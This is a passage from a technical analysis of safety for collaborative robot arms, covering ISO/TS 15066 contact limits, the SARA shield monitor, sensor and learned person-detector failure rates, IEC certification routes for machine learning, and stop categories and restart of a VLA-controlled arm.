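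For the hand, an energy of 0.49 J and a stiffness of 75 N/mm give a force of √(2 × 75,000 × 0.49) = 271 N, slightly below the 280 N in the table. The permitted speed then depends on the robot's reflected mass, which is how heavy the arm feels to someone pushing it at a particular point in a particular direction. Thumm and colleagues calculated a reflected mass of 4.26 kg for the Schunk arm in their experiments.

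If the hand is free, μ is 0.53 kg, and the arm may move at 1.37 m/s. If the hand is clamped against the table, m_H is in effect infinite and μ equals the full 4.26 kg. The limit is then

v = √(2 × 0.49 / 4.26) = 0.48 m/s.

The arm has to be at this speed before it touches anyone. In the model, the force on a clamped hand peaks about 12 milliseconds after contact, but Thumm and colleagues' robot takes up to 100 milliseconds to react to a collision. Stopping or backing away on contact therefore limits how long the arm presses, but happens too late to reduce the initial peak in force.

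### Three answers for one clamped hand

The 0.48 m/s figure uses the higher limit for impacts. Zanella and colleagues recommend the sustained limit wherever the arm could trap somebody. The sustained limit for the hand is 140 N, or 0.13 J, which lowers the speed to 0.25 m/s.

ISO/TS 15066 doesn't settle which is right. Kirschner and colleagues found that it first defines quasi-static contact by whether the person can recoil and later adds that the force must last. A robot that hits a hand against the table and backs off within half a second meets the first definition but not the second. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) interpret the specification as treating such a contact as transient, though they still use an infinite mass for the hand. An integrator who treated the contact as transient but used the specification's 0.6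 kg for the hand would calculate a permitted speed of 1.37 m/s. The same collision therefore has three possible speed limits, the highest more than five times the lowest.

Kirschner and colleagues tested such speeds on four commercial arms, using a force gauge that imitates a clamped hand. They didn't run the arms at the speeds for a free hand, about 1.25 m/s, because they expected forces above the gauge's 500 N limit. Instead, they treated the hand as infinitely heavy and chose speeds that should have kept the force within 280 N.

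| Arm | Mass from the specification's formula (kg) | Speed (m/s) | Force near the base (N) | Force further out (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Emika | 5.54 | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 6.75 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| UR10e | 10.87 | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| Techman TM5-700 | 11.35 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

All four arms exceeded the limit at the position nearer the base, the TM5 by more than half. (Kirschner and colleagues' text puts the UR10e's excess at over 100 N, but the measurement they list is 316 N.)

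Part of the problem is that the specification uses the same estimate of the robot's mass in every posture. It adds the payload to half the mass of all moving parts, although an arm feels much heavier in some directions than in others. Zanella and colleagues cite earlier measurements by Kirschner's group, which showed that the estimate is often too high, making the robot needlessly slow, but misses hazards in some postures.

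A better mass estimate did not make the prediction accurate. For the Franka arm, Kirschner and colleagues calculated a reflected mass of 2.9 kg from a full model of its dynamics. This lower mass allowed a higher speed, 0.55 m/s, but the gauge measured 413 N at that speed. The two-mass model leaves out the motors, which may keep driving the arm into the hand until the controller detects the collision. Kirschner and colleagues suggest that a usable model would have to include the robot's contact sensitivity and braking distance. For contact with a person's back, the two-mass model mostly overestimated the force.

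They recommend measuring the forces instead and recording them in maps that integrators can consult. Without such a map, they estimate that finding a safe speed takes 0.87 hours for one position and one body part, and more than five hours for three positions and two body parts. The integrator has to repeat this whenever the cell changes. If a VLA controls the arm, it could hit the worker almost anywhere within its reach, so testing three positions would not be enough.

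### What sharp edges do to skin

In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024), Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues looked for limits for sharp tools by dropping weighted metal shapes onto animal tissue that couldn't recoil. The shapes were a wedge, a 1.5 mm sheet, and the pointed corner of a tetrahedron, which they call an edge. They ran 351 tests on pigs' dew claws, which resemble human fingers, and 117 on chicken drumsticks, with weights of up to 8 kg and speeds from 0.2 to 2.0 m/s.

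One study concluded that sharp contact without open wounds seems possible below 0.5 m/s, and in some cases up to 1.0 m/s, depending on the mass. To check this, the researchers had a robot push a screwdriver into clamped claws at 0.1 m/s and a circuit board at 0.2 m/s. The screwdriver left imprints in 8 of 16 contacts, and the board in all 13. Neither cut the skin, but the researchers had put the arm in a posture that gave it an unusually low effective mass, less than 2 kg.

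It is uncertain whether human skin would have survived as well. The edge cut pig skin at an average of 496 N and chicken skin at 78 N, and the force needed to cut human skin is probably between the two. Slaughterhouses also heat-treat pig skin, which toughens it.

Kirschner, Yang and colleagues then studied free contact in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024). They fitted the same metal shapes to a pendulum weighted to represent a robot of about 3 to 9 kg, and swung it into a second pendulum carrying a pig's foot or claw. The second pendulum weighed either 2.6 kg, like a hand and forearm, or 6.4 kg, closer to a whole arm. Of 714 valid impacts, 333 cut the skin and 19 went deeper, into tendon or bone. The table shows how often impacts cut the skin for each shape and top speed, with the lighter pendulum first.

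| Shape | Up to 2.0 m/s | Up to 1.0 m/s | Up to 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 19.8% / 31.8% | 0% / 8.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Edge | 54.2% / 62.7% | 25.0% / 31.7% | 0% / 16.7% |
| Sheet | 40.6% / 39.6% | 6.3% / 6.3% | 0% / 0% |

Many cells treat any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. Thumm and colleagues say the final draft of ISO 10218-2 does the same, and object that this does not protect people from heavy robots or sharp tools. In the two-mass model, a blunt arm at 0.25 m/s reaches 0.49 J on a clamped hand once its reflected mass exceeds 15.7 kg. Real arms may reach that energy at a lower mass. If the TM5's force is proportional to its speed, slowing it from 0.28 to 0.25 m/s would still leave a force of 381 N. Kirschner and colleagues report that sharp tools moving at 0.25 m/s or faster easily cut skin in their clamped tests.

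The standards committee has so far changed the wording more than the numbers. According to Kirschner and colleagues, a 2020 draft of ISO 10218-2 moved the conflicting definitions into footnotes and added information on measuring contact forces, which they welcomed but thought insufficient. The final draft of 2024, as Thumm and colleagues describe it, distinguished constrained from unconstrained contact, the terms Kirschner and colleagues had asked for. That draft kept the simple mass formula, and Zanella and colleagues report that Annex M of the 2025 edition carried over the contact limits unchanged. The specification states that its limits rest on restricted data and may change, and the new ISO 15066-1 project on biomechanical thresholds would be the obvious place to change them.

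### Enforcing a contact limit while the arm moves

An integrator can set a single speed limit for the worst case. Zanella and colleagues calculate that this limit would be 0.10 m/s for a Franka arm without a tool, because the worst case is a clamped face. If it were certain that the arm could only hit a hand that is free to move, the arm could average 2.2 m/s. Much of the research on power and force limiting (PFL) aims to recover some of that speed by adjusting the limit during the movement.

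An early example is the safe motion unit, which Sami Haddadin and colleagues proposed in 2012. As Thumm and colleagues describe it, the controller calculates the arm's reflected mass in the direction of the possible contact, looks up the maximum speed allowed for that mass in an injury database, and slows the arm accordingly. The method requires the contact location in advance and assumes that the person is standing still.

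A control barrier function (CBF) can enforce the limit more smoothly. For a clamped hand and a blunt tool, a designer could choose

h = 0.49 − ½ m_R v²,

which is the energy still available before the arm reaches the limit. If the reflected mass stays constant, the CBF condition allows accelerations up to γh / (m_R v). At 0.40 m/s, h is 0.15 J, and with γ = 10 the arm may accelerate at about 0.9 m/s². At 0.48 m/s, it may not accelerate at all. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe a controller that applies CBFs to the PFL speed limits and also makes sure that the arm can stop before a collision.

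Other controllers use an energy tank, a variable that tracks how much energy the arm's movements may still use. If the tank starts below the harmful level and is never refilled, the controller can't put a harmful amount of energy into the arm. Zanella and colleagues mention a reinforcement learning policy that learned its task within such a limit. They also warn that limiting energy isn't sufficient, because an arm that releases a permitted amount very quickly can still move suddenly and dangerously.

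### How SARA shield classifies a contact

SARA shield can allow contact by using the reachable sets it already computes in every cycle. If a robot link and a body part could meet, the shield checks whether the contact could be clamped. It rejects the step if the link's kinetic energy at any point exceeds the limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact.

Clamping requires something on the other side of the hand. The shield therefore starts by checking whether the hand's reachable set also touches a fixed object, such as the table, or a second robot link. At a shared table it nearly always does, so three further tests rule out cases that aren't dangerous:

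- The gap between the link and the table is wider than the body part. The shield uses measurements that 95% of people don't exceed.
- Every point on the link is moving away from the table. Checking only the nearest point isn't enough, because a tilted link can lift at one end while the other end comes down.
- The robot's construction prevents the two links from closing on each other.

If the worker has one hand on top of the other, each hand may be thin enough to pass the first test even though the two together are not. The shield therefore treats body parts that could be touching as a single part, adds up their thicknesses and applies the lowest of their energy limits.

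The table lists the shield's limits for the hand, with the corresponding speeds for a reflected mass of 4.26 kg.

| Tool shape | Clamped hand | Free hand |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J (0.48 m/s) | 0.49 J (0.48 m/s) |
| Sheet | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) | 0.9 J (0.65 m/s) |
| Wedge | 0.05 J (0.15 m/s) | 2.0 J (0.97 m/s) |
| Edge | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.42 m/s) |

The blunt limit is the same in both columns because the shield cautiously counts all of the arm's energy, even though a free hand would absorb only part of it. The limits for sharp tools are less cautious. They allow a wedge to hit a free hand with four times the energy allowed for a blunt tool, because the blunt limit is based on the onset of pain and the wedge limit on visible injuries to pig tissue. A worker hit by the wedge at that energy would probably be hurt, though they might not bleed.

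Thumm and colleagues say that critical skin injuries occur at speeds 5 to 20 times higher in free contact than in clamped contact. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, whom they cite for this, say only that the masses and speeds are "more than double". The shield's own limits imply speeds about three to six times as high in free contact.

The edge limit seems right for the bracket-sorting arm, since nobody can be sure which way a bracket will point once the VLA has picked it up. The gripper would have to slow to 0.10 m/s whenever it could pin a hand to the bench, but could travel at 0.42 m/s past a hand in the air.

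### How much work the arm gets done

To measure what this gains, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks, driving screws and assembling a robot module, next to a stationary robot. The 30 trials lasted three minutes each. They then replayed the recordings to a simulated arm that moved between two points on the table, and measured how much of its path it completed compared with an arm without a safety system.

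| Method, with a blunt tool | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Fixed zone: stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Reduced-speed PFL: never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Dynamic SSM: stop at the last possible moment | 59.2% |
| Full speed, but 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% |
| Haddadin's method, adapted to the shield's clamped limits | 83.4% |
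| SARA shield | 92.6% |

With sharp tools, SARA shield completed 92.5%. Each check took 0.41 milliseconds on average, so speed of computation is no obstacle.

Most of the gain over dynamic SSM comes from allowing gentle contact at all, which raises the figure from 59.2% to 82.3%. Thumm and colleagues attribute the last ten points to distinguishing free contact from clamped contact. That makes sense for sharp tools but is puzzling for blunt ones, because the listed limits for blunt tools are the same for both types of contact, so the classification should make no difference.

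The people in the recordings had no moving arm to react to, so Thumm and colleagues repeated the comparison on the real Schunk arm with a person working beside it. SARA shield completed 93.7% of the path and dynamic SSM completed 55.9%, close to the simulated results.

### The force-gauge and pendulum tests

Thumm and colleagues also checked that the real arm kept to its limits. For clamped contact, the arm hit a force gauge with four tool shapes at stiffness settings for five body parts, five times for each combination. None of the 100 measurements exceeded the permitted force. For sharp tools, they had calculated that force from the energy limit with F = √(2kT), which gives 55 N for an edge on a hand. The test does not show whether 55 N from an edge would break the skin. The researchers entered the position of the imaginary body part by hand, so the test did not depend on sensing a person.

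To test free contact, the arm struck a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg, with the shield's limit set at five levels from 0.1 to 0.7 J. The energy the pendulum received, measured by the height of its swing, was always below the limit.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the pendulum measures only the energy the arm passed on. If a moving mass hits an equal mass at rest and the two stay together, the second mass receives only a quarter of the original energy, so an arm carrying almost four times the permitted energy could pass. Thumm and colleagues assumed an elastic collision, in which an equally heavy pendulum would receive all of the arm's energy. They acknowledge that the low readings at higher speeds may mean this assumption was wrong.

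### A person who moves into the arm

Like the contact-free version of the shield, this version needs the person's position within a known error and delay. To classify contacts, it also needs a model of every fixed object that could trap somebody, because an unmodeled crate left on the bench could turn a contact classified as free into a clamped one. It also needs data on whether an unusually large person is working beside the robot.

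The assumption about the person's own movement is harder to defend. The shield allows for a hand speed of up to 1.6 m/s when calculating where contact could happen, but its energy check leaves the hand's speed out of the impact speed. If a free hand moving at 1.6 m/s meets the edge of a bracket coming the other way at 0.10 m/s, the two-mass model gives 0.76 J, twice the shield's limit for contact between an edge and a free hand.

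Slowing the arm further would hardly help, since the same hand would still hit a stationary bracket with 0.67 J. The integrator can do more by having the brackets deburred before they reach the bin, or by choosing a gripper that covers their edges.

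## Sensing people well enough for a safety function

Monitors that keep the arm away from the worker and monitors that allow gentle contact both rely on a measurement of the worker's position. If the measurement is a few centimetres off or a tenth of a second old, the monitor can compensate by treating more space as occupied. But if the sensor misses the worker altogether, the monitor has no position to add a margin to, and the proof that the arm is safe no longer applies.

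### From a signal to an occupied region

Many position sensors send out light, radio waves or sound and time the echo. Light is so fast that a sensor has to time its echo to within 67 trillionths of a second to get the distance right to a centimetre. Sound is much easier to time, but its speed depends on temperature. If the air is 10°C colder than an ultrasonic sensor assumes, a worker 2 m away appears about 4 cm too far away.

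A stereo camera compares images from two lenses instead. The nearer an object is, the more its position differs between the two images. If the lenses are B metres apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object at distance Z shifts by

s = fB / Z

pixels. With B = 0.12 m and f = 700, a hand 2 m away shifts by 42 pixels. An error of half a pixel changes the calculated distance by about 2.4 cm. At 4 m the same half pixel changes it by about 10 cm, because the error grows with the square of the distance.

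The software then has to decide which measured points belong to a person and where each body part is. The learned tracker in Parma and colleagues' experiment uses a standard layout of body points that ends at the wrists. A monitor using such a tracker has to add the length of the hand and of anything it holds.

Finally, the position is already old when the monitor receives it. Suppose the camera takes 30 images a second, and processing and transmission take 0.067 s. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s could then be anywhere in a ball around the last measured wrist position:

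| Contribution | Added to the radius |
|---|---|
| Hand, from wrist to fingertips | 0.20 m |
| Position error | 0.03 m |
| Wait for the next image, up to 0.033 s | 0.05 m |
| Processing and transmission, 0.067 s | 0.11 m |
| **Total** | **0.39 m** |

This ball has more than seven times the volume of one that allows only for the hand. Its radius does not yet include the distance the hand moves while the arm reacts and brakes.

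The 0.03 m bound is only meaningful if we know how often the true error stays below it. If it holds for 99.7% of measurements, the error from a camera taking 30 images a second will exceed it about once every 11 seconds on average. Many of those errors are harmless because they make the worker appear closer than they are. But a bound that is good enough for a laboratory report can be far too weak for a safety function.

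### What each kind of sensor can miss

The technical specification IEC TS 62998-3, *Safety of machinery* (2023), lists effects that manufacturers of safety-related sensors must analyse for each measuring method. The table applies some of these effects to the shared bench, along with each sensor's more obvious blind spots.

| Sensor | What it measures | What can go wrong at the bench |
|---|---|---|
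| Light curtain | Whether something blocks a beam | It cannot detect a person who is already past the beams |
| Safety laser scanner | Echo time of light, usually in one plane | It misses anything above or below the plane |
| Safety radar | Distance, speed and angle of radio reflections | A motionless person produces no speed signal |
| Time-of-flight camera | Echo time or phase of light at each pixel | Light that also bounces off a steel tray travels further, so a hand can appear too far away |
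| Stereo camera | Shift between two images | A plain sleeve has too little contrast, or a repeating pattern causes a false match |
| Ultrasonic sensor | Echo time of sound | Nearby objects and layers of warm and cold air produce extra echoes |
| Learned pose estimation | Joint positions inferred from images | The network does not recognise a hidden, bent or unusually dressed person |

A light curtain stops the machine when light fails to arrive, so dirt on the lens or a dead lamp also causes a stop. The sensors that rely on echoes lack this advantage because they need a signal to come back, and a surface that returns too little of it looks like empty space. But a light curtain along the edge of the bench would stop the arm every time the worker reached in, which happens throughout most of the shift.

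The sensors also differ in detection capability, the size of the smallest object they reliably detect. A device with a detection capability of 70 mm may not respond to a hand until the forearm has also entered the zone. The separation distance formula accounts for this through its intrusion distance, so a coarser sensor has to stop the arm earlier.

ADAR, a 3D ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, combines echoes by beamforming, a method also used in sonar and medical ultrasound. Robotics and Automation News (2025) gives its range as 5 m and its field of view as 180 by 180 degrees. Sound takes about 29 ms to travel 5 m and back, so detection at that range takes at least that long. According to Wiley Industry News' *Adar One 3D Ultrasonic Sensor Expands Safety Concepts in Robotics* (2026), ADAR's advantage over a laser scanner that covers a single plane is that it detects obstacles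 at different heights, so it could in principle detect the head of someone leaning over the bench.

exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) rates the sensor at PL d and SIL 2, with a category 2 structure and a PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one dangerous failure in about 6.7 million hours. exida, a certification company, lists about 2,950 dangerous hardware failures per billion hours, of which the sensor's own diagnostics detect 2,801. The PFH counts the other 150. It does not count the times when a working sensor receives too faint an echo from a soft sleeve. For that kind of failure, the integrator has to rely on the design process, the detection tests and the limits in the safety manual. The certificate itself gives no minimum object size. It describes the safety function as detecting people, body parts or hazardous objects "larger than the device's detection capability".

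### What IEC TS 61496-4-3 requires of cameras

IEC 61496 is the main family of standards for devices that detect people without touching them. One part, IEC TS 61496-4-3 (*Safety of machinery*, 2022), covers stereo cameras in fixed positions. The device must respond to a test piece anywhere in its three-dimensional detection zone, whether the piece is moving or still. The test pieces are black, grey, white and retro-reflective. The tests also involve low contrast, backgrounds with repeating patterns, and light from other sources, including a second device of the same design.

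The detection zone is surrounded by a tolerance zone, in which the device detects the test piece less reliably than required. This tolerance zone increases the minimum distance between the detection zone and the machine. Under the specification, if an object very close to the lenses reduces detection further out, the device must detect this and lock out, which keeps the machine stopped.

Parma and colleagues credit this specification with helping to bring certified real-time tracking of people to the market, but it leaves out what a device would need for "complex classification or differentiation of the object detected". Its tests can therefore show that something is in the zone, but not that it is a person. A network trained to respond only to people would probably fail these tests, because it should ignore a grey test piece. A network that only calculated distances from the two images might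 fit the specification better, since any large enough object would still trigger the stop.

Such a camera is hard to use at the shared bench because the arm and the brackets are also objects in the zone. The integrator would have to exclude the space the arm occupies at each moment without also excluding a hand next to it. A moving arm also changes the background, which can require additional tests under the specification.

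The working group recommended independent expert review even for conventional stereo vision, and considered the devices unsuitable for safety if a high level of confidence could not be established.

### The route for machine learning

Where IEC TS 61496-4-3 lacks a provision, it refers designers to IEC TS 62998-1, a general specification for any sensor technology. Its companion, IEC TS 62998-3, explicitly allows algorithms that use machine learning models. The manufacturer has to analyse the algorithm like any other, use training data of assured quality, verify how the algorithm and the data affect detection, and check that the test objects represent the intended use.

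For conventional algorithms, the software has to meet the stated safety level under a functional safety standard such as IEC 61508. For machine learning, IEC lets the manufacturer follow standards for systems and software engineering instead. DGUV Test, the testing body of the German accident insurers, notes that neither IEC 61508 nor its machinery counterparts contain specific requirements for AI, so the functional safety standards give manufacturers little guidance on machine learning. If they follow the engineering standards, much depends on the certifier's judgement of what counts as enough evidence.

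The specification's tests for dependable detection are also easier to interpret for conventional sensors than for networks. Manufacturers test at and within the limits of an object's physical properties, such as the least reflective clothing. If a laser scanner detects the darkest cloth at the greatest distance, there is good physical reason to expect it to detect lighter cloth at shorter distances. This reasoning does not hold for a network, which might detect black and white coats but miss a grey one against a grey wall.

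IEC is turning the general part into a full standard. The committee draft, IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026, Slovenian for "Safety of machinery"), covers distinguishing people from other objects. It also sets minimum probabilities that a sensor's measurements or decisions are correct, and limits the performance class an integrator can claim for two combined sensors. The draft was cleared in May 2026 to proceed to a final draft, and IEC's catalogue entry for the project, *Safety of machinery*, lists February 2027 for the next stage.

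### How often learned detectors miss people

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build a learned person detector for a robot cell. The robot arm should stop for people but keep working when an automated vehicle drives past, so the stop depends on the network distinguishing the two. The researchers set up an arm in a laboratory with three ceiling cameras that record colour and depth, and looked for scenes where ordinary detectors fail.

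On 2,520 test images containing 7,532 labelled people, the detector missed 1,897, or about 25%. This is not an estimate of the miss rate in an ordinary factory, because the set was meant to be difficult. Kurzidem and colleagues sort the dangerous situations into three groups, without giving a miss rate for each:

- **Occlusion:** a box that somebody is carrying hides most of their body.
- **Unusual posture:** somebody crouches, lies on the floor or bends down to tie a shoe, whereas most people in common training sets are standing or walking.
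- **Unexpected appearance:** a fire protection suit or a uniform changes a person's outline and colours.

The worker at the bench could fall into all three groups at once while bending over the bin in protective clothing.

The target was PL b, two levels below the default for a robot's protective stop. Kurzidem and colleagues took its upper limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and calculated how many consecutive images it would take for the probability of missing them all to fall below that number. The answer was nine, since 0.2518⁹ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. They add that this works only if the misses are statistically independent, with no systematic errors.

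Even with independent misses, nine images would not be enough, because 4 × 10⁻⁶ is the probability for one sequence of nine images, while the limit for PL b is a rate per hour. A camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 images an hour. If a person is always present, the expected number of runs of at least nine misses is

108,000 × (1 − 0.2518) × 0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.33 per hour,

or one every three hours. To get below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the system would have to tolerate runs of up to 17 images, which take almost 0.6 s. In that time an arm moving at 1.0 m/s and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s close a gap of about 1.5 m.

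The independence assumption is the larger problem. A person tying a shoe for three seconds appears in 90 nearly identical images. If the network misses the person in the first image, it will probably miss them in most of the others, and no practical number of images would bring the rate down to the target.

Kurzidem and colleagues propose to cover these gaps with the additional cameras and with conventional motion detection, which needs no training data. The cameras help when a box hides the person from one side, but they help less with an unfamiliar suit because it looks unfamiliar from every side. Motion detection would find a crouching person who moves, but someone tying a shoelace or working on a bracket may keep almost still. Fraunhofer IKS, the same institute, also describes the camera-based person detection system from its *PROTECT* project as a prototype.

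### When two detectors miss the same person

Two detectors that can each stop the arm protect people much less if their misses have shared causes. To calculate how much less, let p be the miss rate of each detector and β the share of its misses that have a cause in common with the other. To a good approximation, the rate at which both miss the same person is

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers the shared causes, which defeat both detectors at once. The second covers coincidences. For detectors that each miss one person in 1,000, the formula gives:

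| Misses with a shared cause | Both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 person in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2,000 |

If a tenth of each detector's misses come from shared causes, coincidences account for less than 1% of the joint misses. Cutting both detectors' miss rates tenfold would then reduce the joint rate only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the detectors were independent. Reducing the share of misses with shared causes from 10% to 1% would achieve almost as much as improving both detectors.

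A test can expose a large shared cause fairly quickly. In a test with 100,000 people, the expected number of joint misses is 0.1 on average if the two detectors fail independently, but about ten if a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause. Proving that the shared fraction is tiny takes much longer, because at a fraction of 0.1% the expected count is only two per million people, compared with one under full independence. The result also applies only to the kinds of people and scenes in the test, so if nobody wore a protective hood, it doesn't show how hoods affect the two detectors.

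Two networks trained on similar photographs are a poor pair, even if different companies built them, because they can fail for the same reasons. Sensors that work on different physical principles should share fewer causes of failure. For example, a grey coat that makes a worker hard to detect with a camera has little effect on a radar. A metal crate can still hide the worker from both sensors, and an installer who enters the wrong position for the bench can cause errors in both. If the robot stops when either sensor detects a person, it will also stop for each sensor's false alarms.

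### A neural network in a certified saw

The clearest case of a certified machine that uses a neural network to protect people is a table saw with HAND GUARD, a system from the German manufacturer Altendorf. Two cameras film the area around the blade, and when the network detects a hand in danger, the saw lowers the blade beneath the table within a fraction of a second. BGHM, the accident insurer for the German wood and metal industries, certified the machine in May 2022 after IFA, the accident insurers' research institute, tested it.

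There was no standard for such a system, so the insurer and the institute wrote the requirements themselves. These included coping with hand speeds of up to 2 m/s, meeting PL c and detecting hands with adequate reliability (Altendorf, 2022). The functional tests varied skin colour, dirt, tattoos, lighting and hand position (IFA, 2024). The network does not learn while the saw is in use. Each time the operator starts the machine, the blade starts only if the system detects both of the operator's hands.

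Such a start-up test would also suit the robot bench. If the factory bought new gloves that the network could not recognise, the arm would not start in the morning. But the test would not reveal that the network misses gloves when the worker reaches in from behind a box.

Despite the certificate, IFA classified the system as an assistance system, not a protective device, because it uses AI. A protective device would need proof that it recognises all hands in every work situation, and IFA considers such proof impossible for machine learning. The conventional blade guard therefore has to stay. This classification is compatible with PL c if the performance level describes how reliably the control system lowers the blade once the network has detected a hand.

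Conventional sensors haven't been tested on all hands either, but their manufacturers can argue from physics that every hand is thicker than the smallest test piece and reflects more than the darkest one, so a sensor that detects both pieces should detect any hand. Manufacturers have no comparable way to generalize a network's results from the tested hands to all others.

The assistance system can still prevent injuries. IFA notes that operators often adjust the blade guard badly, and the network adds protection when they do. Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026) still describes the product as the only certified system of its kind for sliding table saws. A network at the robot bench could likewise add stops to those of a certified conventional sensor.

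Getting a full protective system certified is slow even without a dispute over AI. Veo Robotics began selling a system for monitoring the distance between people and industrial arms in 2019. Its chief executive says in *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial Safety Standards* (Contreras, 2023) that certification took another two years and a team of 35 engineers, who wrote the safety-rated code from scratch. The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, also reviews every software update. A learned detector would presumably need such a review after each retraining, even one meant only to account for the new gloves.

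## What the robot does after the monitor intervenes

Even when the fallback is only a controlled stop, the designers of a bench-mounted arm have to decide what happens to motor power, what position the arm ends in and how it restarts. These decisions are much harder for a robot that balances on two legs, because it falls over when it loses power.

### Motor power in the three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines stop categories 0, 1 and 2. These are unrelated to the fault-resistance categories in ISO 13849-1. The American standard NFPA 79 also sorts stops into categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024). The middle column of the table follows Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*.

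| Stop category | Power to the motors | What stops and holds a typical arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Mechanical brakes do both |
| 1 | Stays on until the arm has stopped, then goes off | The motors stop the arm, then the brakes hold it |
| 2 | Stays on | The motors do both |

A category 0 stop relies on the fewest parts working, but the mechanical brakes can pull the arm off its path. In a category 1 stop, working motors usually keep the arm on its path, and a timer can limit the damage if they fail. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches category 1 to a drive function called SS1-t, which cuts power after a set time. An arm moving at 1.0 m/s and braking at 2.5 m/s² needs 0.4 s to stop, so the integrator might set the timer to 0.5 s. If the motors failed to brake and the arm kept its speed, it would travel 0.5 m before the power went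 off, instead of stopping within 0.20 m.

Stops also differ in what triggers them. A safety sensor or monitor triggers a protective stop automatically. On the ABB arm controller described in ManualsLib's *Product manual*, presence sensors connect to dedicated inputs for this purpose, and the stop can be category 0 or 1. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. This is only a supplementary measure, since a worker with a trapped hand may be unable to reach the button. A normal stop ends the work, for example when the bin is empty. The VLA may order a normal stop, but nobody's safety should depend on that stop.

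Monitored standstill begins after the arm has stopped with its motors still on. A safety function checks that the joints stay still and cuts the power if one moves. This addresses the main weakness of a category 2 stop, that a stray command could set the arm moving again. wenglor's *Stop Category* advises against using category 2 for a shutdown in the event of danger. With monitored standstill, though, a category 2 stop suits a monitor that intervenes often, because the arm can resume at once and the switches that cut the power wear out more slowly.

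### When a stopped arm is still dangerous

A fixed arm usually has a simple safe state because its base can't fall over and its brakes engage when the power goes off. It can then stay where it is indefinitely without any software. Several exceptions could apply to the bracket-sorting arm.

If the arm stops while pressing a hand against the bench, the brakes keep the hand trapped. Releasing them may let the arm sag further onto the hand. It would be better for the arm to back away slightly before stopping. At the hand stiffness given in ISO/TS 15066, 75 N/mm, moving back about 2 mm would relieve a force of 140 N. But this requires motor power and a direction in which the arm won't trap anything else.

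A robot can still injure someone after the monitor has stopped it. If the gripper needs power to hold a load, the load can fall when that power is cut. A vacuum gripper drops its load when the pump stops, whereas a spring-closed gripper keeps hold of it. A soldering tip can burn someone minutes after the arm stops, and a worker can cut a hand on a stationary bracket. An arm that stops at head height may also be in somebody's way.

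*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends defining approved ways out of an unfinished action and testing them by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments. Random timing is particularly useful with a VLA, because nobody has a list of the positions in which the robot might be interrupted. For some of those positions, the designers may need a fallback that moves the arm to a parking position. The monitor then has to check a longer movement through space that the worker may be using.

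### Restarting a policy that was interrupted

After an emergency stop, releasing the button must not restart the machine. Somebody has to check the area and give a separate command. If every protective stop required the same procedure, a worker whose hands stopped the arm every 30 seconds would have to reset it 960 times in an eight-hour shift. Collaborative cells can therefore let the arm resume automatically after some protective stops, once the sensors show that the person is far enough away.

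Restarting a fixed arm is straightforward for the monitor because an arm at rest already has a verified fallback. Resuming is harder for the VLA because it must continue from a state produced by the intervention rather than by its own actions.

Some movements from the VLA's last short sequence may be left over from before the stop. They are based on an old image, and the bin may have moved since, so the controller should discard them and request new ones. It also has to ignore movements that the VLA commands during the stop. If the VLA commands 2 cm steps ten times a second and the controller adds them up during a three-second stop, the arm would then set off towards a target 60 cm away. The monitor would still prevent a dangerous approach, but the sudden movement could startle the worker.

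Even with fresh images, the VLA may respond badly to a half-gripped bracket. It could also repeat the command that caused the stop, trapping the arm and monitor in a loop. If the VLA, unlike Thumm and Althoff's policy, was not trained with such stops, a conventional program could return the arm to a starting position before the VLA resumes. This takes time and may mean abandoning a bracket, but it makes the VLA's next situation more like its training data.

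### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A humanoid robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. If the brakes suddenly locked them, the robot would become a "standing pendulum" and topple, according to RPTU's German research project *AI-SafeHumanRobot*.

A simple pendulum model shows how little time there is. If the centre of mass is at height L, a small lean θ₀ past the balance point grows approximately as

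θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t / √(L/g)),

where g is 9.81 m/s². For L = 0.9 m, a lean of 2° grows to 30° in about a second. If the robot weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass drops 0.8 m, the fall releases about 470 J. That is nearly a thousand times the 0.49 J limit for blunt contact with a hand, although a person underneath would not absorb all of it.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this problem the "fail-passive gap". A fail-passive machine becomes safe when it loses power, and the usual methods for safety-related controls assume that machines behave this way. The Siemens researchers wanted to find out how much of a humanoid's protective stop they could still assess with those methods.

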